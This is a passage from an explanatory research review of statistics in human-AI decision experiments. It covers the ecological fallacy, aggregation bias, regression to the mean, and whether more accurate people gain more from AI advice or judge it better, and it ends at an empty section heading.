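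Both results can be true. Suppose 8% of immigrants are illiterate in each of two states. In the first, immigrants make up 30% of the population, and 1% of the native-born are illiterate. In the second, immigrants make up 5%, and 6% of the native-born are illiterate. The overall illiteracy rates are 3.1% and 6.1%. Immigrants are less literate than the native-born in both states, but the state with more immigrants has about half the illiteracy rate. Someone who saw only the state totals might conclude that immigrants were more literate than the native-born.

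Robinson explained that group totals do not determine which characteristics occur together in individuals. A state's totals give the number of immigrants and the number of illiterate people, but not the number who are both. Similarly, a published experiment may report participants' average accuracy when working alone and the average team score, but not whether the people who were most accurate alone also gained the most from working with AI.

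He also worked out how the correlations fit together. Rearranged, his equation is

r = η_X η_Y r_B + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_W

Here r is the correlation among all individuals, r_B is the correlation among group averages, and r_W is the average correlation among individuals within a group. η_X² and η_Y² are the shares of the variation in each characteristic that lie between groups. For example, if 4% of the variation in both foreign birth and illiteracy lay between states, the state averages would contribute only −0.021 to the overall correlation of 0.118, because nearly all the variation would be among people in the same state. The correlation within states would then have to be about 0.145 to produce the overall figure.

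The strength of a correlation among groups is also a poor guide to its strength among individuals. For race and illiteracy, Robinson found correlations of 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 among states and 0.946 among nine larger regions. Averaging over larger groups removed more of the variation among individuals and made the relation look stronger. Similarly, studies in which humans were more accurate could differ greatly from studies in which the AI was more accurate, even if the relation among individual participants is weak.

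### When the relation reverses inside every study

The same thing could happen with accuracy and discernment. The next table describes three invented studies. Discernment is in percentage points, measured as it was for Ana and Ben. For each study, the last two columns show one participant whose accuracy is below the study's average and one whose accuracy is above it.

| Study | Average accuracy alone | Average discernment | Less accurate participant | More accurate participant |
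|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 45 | 54% alone, discernment 48 | 66% alone, discernment 42 |
| B | 75% | 55 | 69% alone, discernment 58 | 81% alone, discernment 52 |
| C | 90% | 65 | 84% alone, discernment 68 | 96% alone, discernment 62 |

Across the studies, discernment rises by 10 points for every 15 points of accuracy, as we would expect under the trust hypothesis. But within each study, the more accurate participant's discernment is 6 points lower than the less accurate participant's. Using the study averages to predict the discernment of the more accurate participant in study B would therefore give 59, when the actual value is 52.

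One possible cause is that answers are easier to check in some tasks than in others. In study C, people might identify birds from photographs, where they can compare the AI's answer with the color of the bird's head. In study A, they might judge hotel reviews, which contain little they can verify. Being able to check would raise both their accuracy when working alone and their ability to spot bad advice. Within a study, everyone does the same task, so that advantage is the same for all participants. The more accurate ones might then be worse at telling good advice from bad because they are confident in their own answers and pay less attention to the AI's.

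The averages are also consistent with the opposite explanation. If we swapped the two discernment scores in each row, the study averages would stay the same, but more accurate people would discern better in every study, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest.

Pooling all the participants into one analysis does not automatically solve the problem. Suppose each study has the two people in the table and a third with average scores. A single line through all nine people slopes upward, with discernment rising by 0.51 points for each point of accuracy. The slope is positive because 86% of the variation in accuracy lies between the studies, so the line mostly reflects differences between tasks.

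### Separating the two associations

A regression can estimate the two relations separately:

y_ij = α + β_W (x_ij − x̄_j) + β_B x̄_j + u_j + e_ij

The subscript i stands for a person and j for a study. The terms are:

- y_ij, the outcome for that person, such as discernment or augmentation
- x_ij, the person's accuracy alone, and x̄_j, the average accuracy of participants in the same study
- α, the intercept, which sets the overall level
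- β_W, the within-study association: how much the outcome changes for each point by which a person is more accurate than the study's average
- β_B, the between-study association: how much a study's average outcome changes for each point of average accuracy
- u_j, whatever else makes the outcome higher or lower for everyone in a study
- e_ij, whatever else makes it higher or lower for that person, including chance

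In the invented example, α is 5, β_W is −0.5 and β_B is 0.67. For the more accurate person in study B, the equation gives 5 − 0.5 × 6 + 0.67 × 75, or 52. A meta-regression of published averages can estimate only β_B, because x_ij − x̄_j averages zero in every study. If we read the trust hypothesis as a claim about people, it concerns β_W.

The two coefficients are equal if a study's average accuracy makes no further difference once we know a person's own accuracy. Rewriting the equation makes this condition visible:

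y_ij = α + β_W x_ij + (β_B − β_W) x̄_j + u_j + e_ij

In the example, β_B − β_W is 1.17. Someone who scores 75% alone has a discernment of 55 in study B but would have 72.5 in study C, where average accuracy is 15 points higher. The coefficients are equal only if people with the same accuracy have the same expected discernment whatever their study's average accuracy. This fails if bad advice is also easier to spot on tasks where people are more accurate, or if researchers pair those tasks with a different kind of AI.

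In some fields, the group average itself can affect individuals, as when a pupil learns more in a class of strong pupils. Such an effect is unlikely in most human-AI experiments, because participants work alone and usually never meet. If β_B and β_W really differ in these experiments, the cause is probably another difference between the studies, such as their tasks, software or recruitment.

Estimates of β_W and β_B may also differ because accuracy scores are noisy, even if the true coefficients are equal. If true accuracy within a study has a standard deviation of 8 points, it varies about as much as the chance error in one person's score on 30 questions. Half the variance in measured scores is then chance, so the estimated β_W will be only about half its true size. A study average based on 22 people has much less noise, so it hardly affects the estimate of β_B. A small estimated β_W therefore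 may not mean that individual accuracy matters little.

### Why the AI's accuracy cancels

The moderator in the meta-analysis is relative accuracy, so x might instead be the human's accuracy minus the AI's. If everyone in a study works with the same AI, whose accuracy is a_j, and h_ij is the person's accuracy, then

x_ij − x̄_j = (h_ij − a_j) − (h̄_j − a_j) = h_ij − h̄_j

When people in a study use the same AI, its accuracy cancels out of comparisons between their accuracy gaps. If the AI is right 73% of the time, people who score 65% and 85% have gaps of −8 and +12 points. The 20-point difference between them would be the same if the AI were right 95% of the time. Such within-study comparisons therefore provide information only about human ability, and cannot show what would happen to the same person if the AI improved.

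The data from Cabrera and colleagues have this limitation because every participant saw the AI make eight mistakes in 30 cases. Comparing participants could show whether those who are better at identifying birds also make better use of that particular AI. To learn how the AI's accuracy affects people, researchers would have to vary it, preferably by randomly assigning participants to a stronger or weaker AI on the same task.

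The between-study term has a related problem because it assumes that raising human accuracy by one point has the same effect as lowering AI accuracy by one point. A study with people at 60% and an AI at 50% has the same gap as one with people at 90% and an AI at 80%, but people seem unlikely to use advice in the same way in both. Entering average human accuracy and AI accuracy as separate terms would avoid that assumption, although both could still reflect differences between tasks.

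### Evidence from medical trials

Medical researchers face the same statistical problem when they ask which patients benefit most from a treatment. Here the treatment is access to an AI, and a participant's accuracy without it takes the place of a patient's age or blood test result. In some medical cases, researchers have been able to compare an analysis of averages with an analysis of individual patients.

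Berlin, Santanna and colleagues (2002), in *Individual patient‐ versus group‐level data meta‐regressions for the investigation of treatment effect*, examined five randomized trials, with 628 patients in total, of a therapy meant to protect transplanted kidneys. In the individual patient data, the therapy worked significantly better in the roughly 15% of patients who already had high levels of certain antibodies. When they analyzed group-level data with several statistical methods, they found no such difference.

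If the therapy saved the kidneys of 20 in every 100 high-antibody patients and did nothing for the rest, the average benefit would be 2 percentage points in a trial where 10% of patients had high antibodies and 4 points where 20% did. With only five trials, chance could easily obscure that small difference in averages, even though the benefit differs by 20 points between the two kinds of patient. Likewise, even if relative accuracy had shown no association with team performance across studies, it could still have mattered for individuals.

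Averages can also suggest a relation that individual data do not support. Hua, Burke and colleagues (2016), in *One‐stage individual participant data meta‐analysis models*, re-examined five epilepsy trials to see whether the effect of treatment depended on age. When their model combined information from within and between the trials, the estimated interaction was −0.011 (95% confidence interval −0.019 to −0.003). When they separated the two sources, the within-trial estimate was −0.007 (−0.019 to 0.005). The evidence for an age effect was now much weaker, because much of the apparent certainty had come from comparing different trials. Age could still matter, since the wider interval includes the original estimate.

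Researchers often overlook the risk. Geissbühler and colleagues judged that 53 of the 81 medical reviews they examined (65%) were open to the ecological fallacy, because their meta-regressions used averages of patient characteristics, such as mean age or the percentage of women. The share was similar in reviews from 2002 and 2012. Of the 57 reviews that had this problem or another they looked for, only two frankly discussed the limitations.

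A review can be open to the fallacy even if its conclusion is true and it makes no claim about individuals. By the same criterion, the relative-accuracy analysis in the 2024 meta-analysis would also be open to it, because average human accuracy is an average of a personal characteristic. The meta-analysis commits the fallacy only if it presents the result as evidence about individuals, and offering the trust explanation as a hypothesis does not do that.

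### Confounding between trials

Medical researchers usually call this problem aggregation bias. Siegel, Koopmeiners and colleagues (2025), in *Examining covariate-specific treatment effects in individual participant data meta-analysis*, describe it as a form of confounding between trials. Randomization within each trial does not balance the differences between trials, so any of those differences can distort a comparison that combines trials.

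They demonstrated this by simulating five trials of a COVID-19 treatment, with 100,000 patients in each. The share of patients who already had antibodies ranged from 10% to 70%. The treatment was less effective in trials where more patients had antibodies, as might happen if vaccination spread while the virus evolved to escape the drug. Within every trial, patients with and without antibodies benefited equally. Yet a model that pooled the patients without separating the trials found that the treatment worked better in those without antibodies.

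The same problem can arise with human-AI teams, as in this invented example of two studies of equal size. In the first, an AI raises everyone's accuracy by 12 points, and 80% of participants score below 70% alone. In the second, a different AI on a different task raises everyone's accuracy by 4 points, and 20% score below 70% alone. Pooling the participants gives an average gain of 10.4 points for those who score below 70% alone and 5.6 for the rest. Less accurate people appear to benefit more, but within each study everyone gains the same amount.

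Siegel and colleagues identify a second source of bias, which arises when trials put different proportions of patients in the treatment group. A pooled model can again find a false interaction if a patient characteristic predicts the outcome more strongly in some trials than in others, and those trials also treat an unusual proportion of their patients. Human-AI experiments could have this problem too, because those that test several versions of an AI against one unaided group have more people working with AI than without it, while simpler experiments may split participants evenly.

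### Pooling individual records

An individual participant data meta-analysis avoids aggregation bias by collecting every participant's record from each study and analysing the differences among people who took part in the same study. For human-AI teams, it could work like this:

1. Obtain each person's accuracy alone and with the AI, plus the first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer on each case if the outcome is discernment.
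2. Subtract the study's average accuracy from each participant's own accuracy. Statisticians call this centering.
3. Estimate how the outcome changes with centered accuracy, while allowing the average outcome to differ freely between studies.
4. Combine the within-study estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

Researchers can also do this in a single model if it keeps the within-study and between-study terms separate. Siegel and colleagues note that the two approaches usually give very similar results if they make the same assumptions. In the invented example with studies A, B and C, the slope is −0.5 in every study, so the combined estimate is −0.5, and differences in difficulty between the tasks no longer affect it.

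Even with individual records, an analysis can mislead if it mixes within-study and between-study information. Siegel and colleagues cite a review of 100 individual participant data meta-analyses, of which only 15% reported separating the two. They suspect that many researchers assume randomization within trials already protects them. Finding no significant difference between β_W and β_B doesn't make mixing safe either, because such tests often have too little data to detect a difference.

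Pooling studies would help because a single experiment is usually too small to measure discernment precisely. If someone disagrees with the AI on only ten cases, their measured discernment has a standard error of roughly 30 points. With 25 such participants, whose accuracy varies by 8 points, the standard error of β_W is about 0.75, too large to distinguish −0.5 from 0.67 reliably. Pooling forty such studies would reduce it to about 0.12.

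Some experiments cannot contribute even if their researchers share all their data. For 172 of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis, different people worked with and without the AI. Participants in the AI condition of these experiments have no score for working alone unless the researchers also gave them a practice test or recorded their answers before showing the advice. Otherwise, x_ij is missing for the people whose reliance we want to measure.

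Centering also does not remove shared-term bias, which makes β_W too negative when the outcome is augmentation. Researchers would still need a separate measure of accuracy or a model of the measurement error to correct for it.

A within-study association also doesn't show that accuracy causes good judgement about advice. Researchers can randomly assign people to use an AI, but they can't randomly assign accuracy. The most accurate participants in a study may also be more experienced, more motivated or more used to working with software. Centering removes differences between studies, but not these differences between people. A training program that improves accuracy might therefore fail to improve judgement about advice, even if the two are correlated among untrained participants.

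More detailed data from a study would not help much in judging the effect of a feature that was the same for everyone in it. One example is outcome feedback, which Berger and colleagues linked to synergy. If a study gave everyone feedback, its individual records contain no comparison with people who did not get it.

### Decisions about whole groups

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages, but those averages are still useful for the many decisions about AI that apply to whole groups. A hospital may have to choose one procedure for all its X-rays, and a company may have to decide which of several tasks should get an AI assistant. Both need to know how the average team will perform on each task. Results from similar studies can help them estimate this, even if relative accuracy is only a marker of differences in task or type of AI.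 The average doesn't depend on whether the gains go mainly to the most accurate staff or the least accurate.

Suppose that studies A, B and C describe three tasks in the same company, which wants to introduce AI advice where its staff can best tell good advice from bad. It should choose task C, where average discernment is highest. The negative relation between accuracy and discernment within each study is no reason to choose A. Inferring from that relation that the task with the most accurate staff must be the worst choice would be the reverse mistake. *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research* calls this the atomistic fallacy, inferring a relation among groups from a relation among individuals.

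Individual data are not always closer to the truth, either. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticizes the belief that associations among individuals are inherently better evidence of causes than associations among groups. *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* observes that the term "ecological fallacy" has become shorthand for doubts about any area-level measure, even when the model avoids the fallacy. Which data are better depends on the question and on what else differs between the groups or people being compared.

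Decisions about particular people need within-study evidence. If a hospital wants to give the AI only to some of its radiologists, or let only the most accurate ones override it, the averages in the meta-analysis can't justify either rule. The second rule could work well if discernment rises with accuracy among radiologists who read the same images. If discernment falls with accuracy, as in the invented studies, the rule would let only the radiologists who are worst at knowing when to override the AI do so.

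## Within one study, do less accurate people gain more from AI?

When researchers measure the same people's accuracy with and without an AI, the less accurate people usually appear to improve more. Part of that difference comes from how the gains are calculated. With that part removed, the difference is clear among 732 people who guessed ages from photographs but barely detectable among 227 radiologists.

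### The radiology experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability that each possible finding, such as an enlarged heart, was present. They did this with the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history added, with an AI's predictions added, and with both added. A finding counted as present if five experienced chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%, so accuracy here means agreement with experts.

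The experiment combined three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases and saw no case twice. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it, so a second look at the X-ray could explain some of the change.

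Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI with each radiologist using the AUC, the probability that a random case with the finding gets a higher rating than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of human and AI judgements had an AUC of 0.88.

Yet the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, even though the radiologists moved their probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Their performance improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and worsened when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

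An average gain of zero could mean that nobody gained, or that some radiologists gained and others lost. Yu and colleagues (2024) examined this in 140 of the radiologists, using all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the experts' average, on a scale from 0 to 100. After they adjusted for chance, the half of the radiologists who benefited most had reduced their error by 0.47 points on average, while the other half's error had increased by 0.36 points.

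The radiologists therefore differed in how much they benefited, but it was hard to predict who would benefit. Years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict it. Radiologists with larger unaided errors improved slightly more, but the relationship was not statistically significant overall. When the 15 findings were tested separately, it was significant for three of them, and for none after correcting for the number of tests.

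### Why the same answers cannot measure both ability and gain

Yu and colleagues would have reached the opposite conclusion with a simpler method. When they used the same unaided cases to measure both a radiologist's error and the improvement with AI, each extra point of error was associated with 0.31 points more improvement, which was highly significant. The association was no longer significant when they used separate cases for the two measurements.

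Regression to the mean distorts the simpler method's results, creating the same shared-term bias among individuals as among studies. A radiologist who does badly by chance on the unaided cases gets both a lower ability score and a larger measured gain from AI.

In an invented example, an AI raises everyone's accuracy by exactly 5 points. True unaided accuracy averages 75%, and half the variance in scores comes from luck, as in the earlier example of a 30-question test. A person's true accuracy therefore lies, on average, halfway between their score and 75%.

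| Unaided score | True accuracy, on average | Accuracy with AI | Gain over the same unaided score | Gain over a new unaided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 70% | 75% | +10 | +5 |
| 75% | 75% | 80% | +5 | +5 |
| 85% | 80% | 85% | 0 | +5 |

In the fourth column the weakest people seem to gain the most and the strongest nothing, although everyone gained the same amount. When the true gain is constant, the size of the false relation is

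false slope = − chance variance / (true variance + chance variance)

which is −0.5 here. Longer tests reduce it, because they contain less chance variance.

The last column shows the remedy, which is to split the unaided questions into two sets. One set measures ability and the other provides the baseline for the gain, so luck on the first set doesn't affect the baseline.

Yu and colleagues left out one case at a time, because splitting the cases in half would waste data. For each case, they used the radiologist's error on that case to measure improvement and all the radiologist's other unaided cases to measure ability.

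Split samples remove the false relation, but noise in the ability score can still make a real one look weaker than it is. Yu and colleagues applied a second correction for this.

### Accuracy and confidence among radiologists

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the same experiment with all 227 radiologists and also left out one case at a time. Yu and colleagues had measured distances between probabilities, but Martin counted each answer as right or wrong, treating a probability above 50% as "present". By this measure, the radiologists' accuracy rose by about half a percentage point with the AI, from 90.09% to 90.61%.

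Martin also measured calibration, which is how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right only 90% of the time is off by 5 points. The table shows how many percentage points the gain from AI changed with each standard deviation of ability or calibration.

| Model | Ability | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ability only | −0.339 (p = 0.052) | |
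| Calibration only | | −0.009 (p = 0.960) |
| Both together | −0.685 (p = 0.005) | 0.493 (p = 0.026) |

In the first row, a radiologist one standard deviation below average in ability would gain about 0.9 points from the AI, and one who was one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.2. This difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The ability coefficient doubles in the last row because the more accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated. The three models together imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between the two traits (−0.685 + 0.7 × 0.493 is about −0.34). Less accurate radiologists had more errors for the AI to correct, but they also tended to misjudge their own accuracy, which was associated with smaller gains. These tendencies partly or wholly offset each other in the first two rows.

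A hospital that knows only how accurate its radiologists are should use −0.339 to predict who will gain from AI. The larger coefficient compares radiologists whose confidence is off by the same amount. Among overconfident radiologists, that comparison is rather artificial, because the more accurate radiologist is also more confident.

The ability result is fairly stable. Its coefficient stayed negative in every variation Martin tried, including different expert standards and each of the three designs alone. Support for calibration is weaker. In the separate analyses of each design, calibration was significant only in the third, which introduced the AI and a second look at the case together. It was also not significant with an alternative measure that groups answers by their stated probability.

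Martin also ran the analysis on 140 radiologists from a list that came with the data, possibly the same ones that Yu and colleagues studied. The ability coefficient was −0.431 (p = 0.195) and the calibration coefficient was 0.337 (p = 0.246). The confidence interval for ability runs from −1.08 to 0.22, so the result for this smaller group is compatible with both the full result and no relation.

The two analyses therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, less accurate radiologists gained slightly more, but neither found clear evidence of this pattern from ability alone. The pattern is clear only after adjusting for calibration, in an analysis that Martin did not preregister. Martin is also a coauthor of the earlier experiment that suggested the adjustment.

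### Measuring ability on separate photographs

In that earlier experiment, reported in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) showed 160 photographs to 732 people recruited online and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. They randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's estimate for 80 of the photographs, while the other 239 saw no AI estimates.

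The study measured ability and calibration on 80 photographs that everyone judged unaided, and measured the outcome on the other 80. The control group shows how well people of a given ability do on the second set without the AI, so improvement after an unlucky first set cannot be mistaken for a gain from the AI.

The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%. The gain was 1.6 points larger for each standard deviation lower in ability, or 2.2 points larger with calibration held fixed. Each standard deviation of better calibration added 1.4 points to the gain. All three differences were statistically significant. As among the radiologists, less able people gained more, but here the pattern is clear even without calibration in the model. One reason may be that this AI helped far more, so the differences in gains were larger and easier to detect.

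Even 80 photographs give a noisy measure of ability. In the appendix to the version published in *Management Science*, Caplin and colleagues repeatedly split those photographs into random halves and used the scores from one half to correct for noise in the scores from the other. In the model that included both ability and calibration, this correction changed the ability coefficient from −2.16 to −4.82 and the calibration coefficient from 1.35 to 1.84.

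The jump in the ability coefficient exaggerates the change. Each coefficient is per standard deviation of measured ability, and scores from 40 photographs spread more widely than scores from 80 because luck affects them more. The share of the more able people's advantage that the AI removed is a fairer comparison. In the models without calibration, it was 39% before the correction (1.57 of 4.05 points) and 34% after it (3.86 of 11.24). In both cases, the AI narrowed the differences between people but left the more able ones ahead.

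Grouping people by something other than their answers also avoids the false relation. In a randomized experiment with a generative AI assistant, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) compared participants with less and more education on a task that involved finding the root cause of a problem.

| Group | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Gain | Share of failures removed |
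|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less education | 49.5% | 84.1% | 34.6 points | 69% |
| More education | 64.7% | 88.1% | 23.4 points | 66% |

The less educated group gained 11.2 points more, a significant difference. But the assistant removed about two-thirds of the failures in both groups (last column, calculated from the same percentages). The less educated participants may have gained more because they had more failures to remove, not because they made better use of the AI. Education is also only a rough guide to accuracy, so this comparison cannot replace one based on people's own scores.

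### Low, middle and high performers

Berger and colleagues compared people of different ability in five datasets: two on skin cancer and one each on colonoscopy, deepfake videos and predictions of rearrest. In all five, the same people judged the same cases with and without AI advice. Within each dataset, they divided people by unaided accuracy into equal groups of low, middle and high performers. All three groups did better with the AI than alone, and people who were more accurate alone were also more accurate with advice.

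Regression to the mean may affect these comparisons, because Berger and colleagues formed the groups from the same unaided answers that served as the baseline, and they describe no correction. Some tests were very short, such as the deepfake one, in which 304 people judged about 10 videos each. If all 304 had the same true accuracy of 70%, luck alone would put the top third about 30 percentage points ahead of the bottom third. This is much less of a problem in the colonoscopy data, where each of the 21 doctors judged 504 videos.

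The bias is also smaller in the deepfake and rearrest studies, and in one of the two skin cancer studies, because their two-step design let people keep a lucky first answer.

The bias makes low performers' gains look too large and high performers' gains too small. The finding that high performers also improved is more reliable because it appeared despite the bias. A larger gain for low performers would need to be checked on separate cases before it counted as evidence.

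Berger and colleagues also compared ordinary advice with a procedure in which the person and the AI answer separately and, if their answers differ, a second person decides. This procedure was more accurate than advice by 8 points when the first person was a low performer, 3.2 points for a middle performer and 1.9 points for a high performer. A second person drawn from the whole group will usually be more accurate than a low performer, so these figures do not show that low performers used advice badly.

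### Gaining over oneself and beating the AI

All of these gains are augmentation, and the people with the most augmentation may have the least synergy.

The photograph experiment lets us compare the two outcomes. The AI ranked among the top 6% of unaided participants and was right on about 76% of the judgements, based on the counts in the published appendix. The next table combines the 76% figure with Caplin and colleagues' regression for ability alone.

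| Measured ability | Human alone | With AI | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 61.9% | 69.8% | +7.8 | −6.5 |
| Average | 66.0% | 72.2% | +6.3 | −4.0 |
| One above | 70.0% | 74.7% | +4.7 | −1.5 |
| Two above | 74.1% | 77.2% | +3.1 | +1.0 |

The least able people improved the most on their own scores without AI, but they also fell furthest short of the AI's score. Only the people in the bottom row would be expected to beat both their own scores and the AI's, and they gained the least. The estimate for that row is the least certain because it relies on a straight line fitted mostly to people nearer the average. But the overall pattern agrees with a direct count, in which 68% of the people who had the AI's help scored lower than they would have by copying its answers.

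If everyone put a weight of 0.61 on their own answers and gained 2.3 points from choosing well, the weighted-average model would reproduce all four rows of the table. Less able people would then gain more only because the AI was further ahead of them, so the table does not imply that more able people judged the advice better.

To find out what happens to people who are more accurate than the AI, researchers have to analyze them separately. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) argues against averaging all participants for this reason, and divides them at the AI's own accuracy, 58.3%. Like any grouping by score, this division needs care, because some people will score above the cutoff by luck, and their accuracy with the AI will then look like a decline.

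*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) grouped people by their unaided accuracy in an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Less accurate people gained more from the AI. Working alone, a middle group of 33 people scored significantly below the AI, and a top group of nine scored significantly above it. The same unaided scores were used to form the groups and to measure the gains, so the experiment probably overstates how much more the less accurate people gained. Nine is also a very small sample of the people who matter most here, those who can beat the AI alone.

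*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports an experiment in which some participants did an exercise meant to bring their confidence into line with their actual accuracy. The AI was right 75% of the time. Participants who did the exercise averaged 78% before seeing the AI's advice, and their final answers were more accurate than both the AI's answers and their own first answers. Without the exercise, neither participants' first answers nor their final answers were more accurate than the AI's.

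This evidence supports the idea that calibration matters, and it comes from an intervention instead of a correlation. But the exercise may have worked partly by improving people's first answers, which would have helped them beat the AI even if they used its advice no better than before.

### How far this matches the pattern across studies

In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, augmentation was larger when the AI was better than the human at the task. Similarly, less accurate people, who are further behind the AI, gained more in the photograph experiment and probably slightly more in the radiology experiment. The photograph data also match the direction of the synergy result, since people further behind the AI fell further short of it when they worked together.

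The effect sizes in the meta-analysis and these experiments cannot be compared, because the meta-analysis measures the difference between two groups of studies in standard deviations between participants, while the experiments estimate how a gain in percentage points changes with a person's ability. Everyone in an experiment had the same AI, so the results also cannot show what would happen if the AI improved. The meta-analysis has no measure of calibration to compare with the radiologists' results.

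Taken as a single study, the radiology experiment is also an exception to the study-level pattern. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, so by that pattern the average gain should have been large, but it was close to zero. We can infer little about a group's average gain from how gain varies with accuracy among its members.

There is least evidence for the other half of the pattern, that the team outperforms both the human and the AI when the human is the more accurate of the two. Few people in the photograph experiment were more accurate on their own than the AI. About 50 of the 227 radiologists had a higher AUC than the AI, enough to study, but Martin's regressions fit one line to all the radiologists and do not show whether those 50 improved with its help.

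## Are more accurate people better at judging AI advice?

The trust hypothesis of Vaccaro and colleagues is that people who are more accurate than an AI also know better when to trust it. Testing this requires records of individual decisions. The records so far do not show that more accurate people are better at judging AI advice. People in these records often keep their first answer whether or not the AI is right.

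### Measuring reliance on single decisions

In two-step experiments, researchers often calculate two rates from the cases where a person's first answer and the AI's advice disagree:

- relative AI reliance = the share of wrong first answers that people correct after seeing correct advice
- relative self-reliance = the share of right first answers that people keep after seeing wrong advice

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) measured both rates among 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years of experience. Each doctor rated 24 skin lesions on a slider from benign to malignant, saw an AI's rating of each, and could then revise their own. The AI was wrong on five of the lesions. The doctors corrected their initial answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases where only the AI was right (10%),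 and kept it in 487 of the 569 cases where only they were right (86%).

Someone who never changes an answer scores 100% on self-reliance, so a high rate doesn't demonstrate discernment. The doctors abandoned 14% of their right answers and corrected 10% of their wrong ones, so their discernment was −4 percentage points. The scoring may explain part of this. Ratings near the middle of the slider counted as wrong, so a doctor who became slightly less sure could lose a right answer without accepting the AI's. Still, these figures show little sign of discernment. The doctors' accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, while copying the AI would have scored 79%.

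For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a share of the initial distance:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

In a forecasting experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people moved on average 38% of the way to one AI source's forecast, 41% of the way to another's and 44% of the way to a human expert's. This measure does not show whether they moved further when the advice was better.

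### What people do when the AI disagrees

Berger and colleagues compiled the largest collection of such records, combining ten datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and judging whether hotel reviews were genuine. The original experiments date from 2019 to 2024, so most of the AI systems are older classifiers. They were right 77% of the time.

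The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In 21% of all cases, the AI was right and the person was wrong, and people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of these. In 13% of all cases, the person was right and the AI was wrong, and people kept their own answer in 80% of these.

Out of 100 cases, people would therefore correctly settle about 7 of the 21 disagreements in which the AI is right and 10 of the 13 in which they are right. That is about 52% of all disagreements, which is better than the 38% they would settle correctly by never following the AI but worse than the 62% they would settle correctly by always following it.

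Having already given an answer may be part of the problem. Berger and colleagues tested an alternative procedure in which a second person breaks the tie without seeing the advice or the first person's answer. The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. This settles about 62% of disagreements correctly, as many as always following the AI. The 18-point gap between the two agreement rates is larger than the 14-point discernment of people who saw the advice. Someone can thus appear to tell good advice from bad by judging the case without considering the advice.

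Only three of the ten datasets show adoption of advice directly, because they come from experiments in which people revised an answer they had just given. In another three, doctors judged the same cases again with advice, at least two weeks later in the colonoscopy study, and might have changed some answers even without it. For the remaining four, Berger and colleagues inferred the adoption rates by comparing people who had advice with a separate group who did not.

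### Separating discernment from willingness

Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out why people did worse than they could have. This method separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. In this model, the person forms an impression of how likely each piece of advice is to be right. Correct advice seems more convincing on average, but some wrong advice seems more convincing than some correct advice. The person accepts any advice that seems convincing enough.

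The model needs two rates, both from cases where the person and the AI disagree. The hit rate is how often the person accepts correct advice, and the false alarm rate is how often they accept wrong advice. They give two measures:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better discernment, and a d′ of zero means no discernment. A positive c means the person tends to reject advice, and a negative c means they tend to accept it.

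The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. The next table keeps d′ at 0.43 and changes only the person's willingness to accept advice. The calculation uses the model's assumption that impressions of correct and wrong advice vary equally.

| Willingness to accept advice | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Disagreements settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
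| As observed (c = 0.63) | 34% | 20% | 52% |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 58% | 42% | 58% |
| Best possible (c = −1.12) | 91% | 82% | 63% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 62% |

The gap between the two acceptance rates is 14 points in the top row, 17 in the second and 9 in the third, though discernment as measured by d′ is the same in all three. Subtracting one rate from the other can therefore make two people seem to differ in discernment when they differ only in how willing they are to accept advice.

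With this little discernment, a person does best by accepting nearly all advice, but this resolves only about 1% more of the disagreements correctly than accepting all of it. Over all cases, that adds less than half a percentage point of accuracy. Accepting advice more readily would close most of the team's gap to the AI, but people would need better discernment to beat the AI by a useful margin.

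The best c is zero if the person and the AI are equally accurate, negative if the AI is more accurate, and positive if the person is more accurate.

The same shortfall can therefore have different causes in different datasets. On hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. People had low discernment and accepted too little advice, and accepting more would have made them much more accurate even without better discernment. On book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their willingness to accept advice was already close to neutral, so a large improvement would have required better discernment.

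### Comparing more and less accurate people

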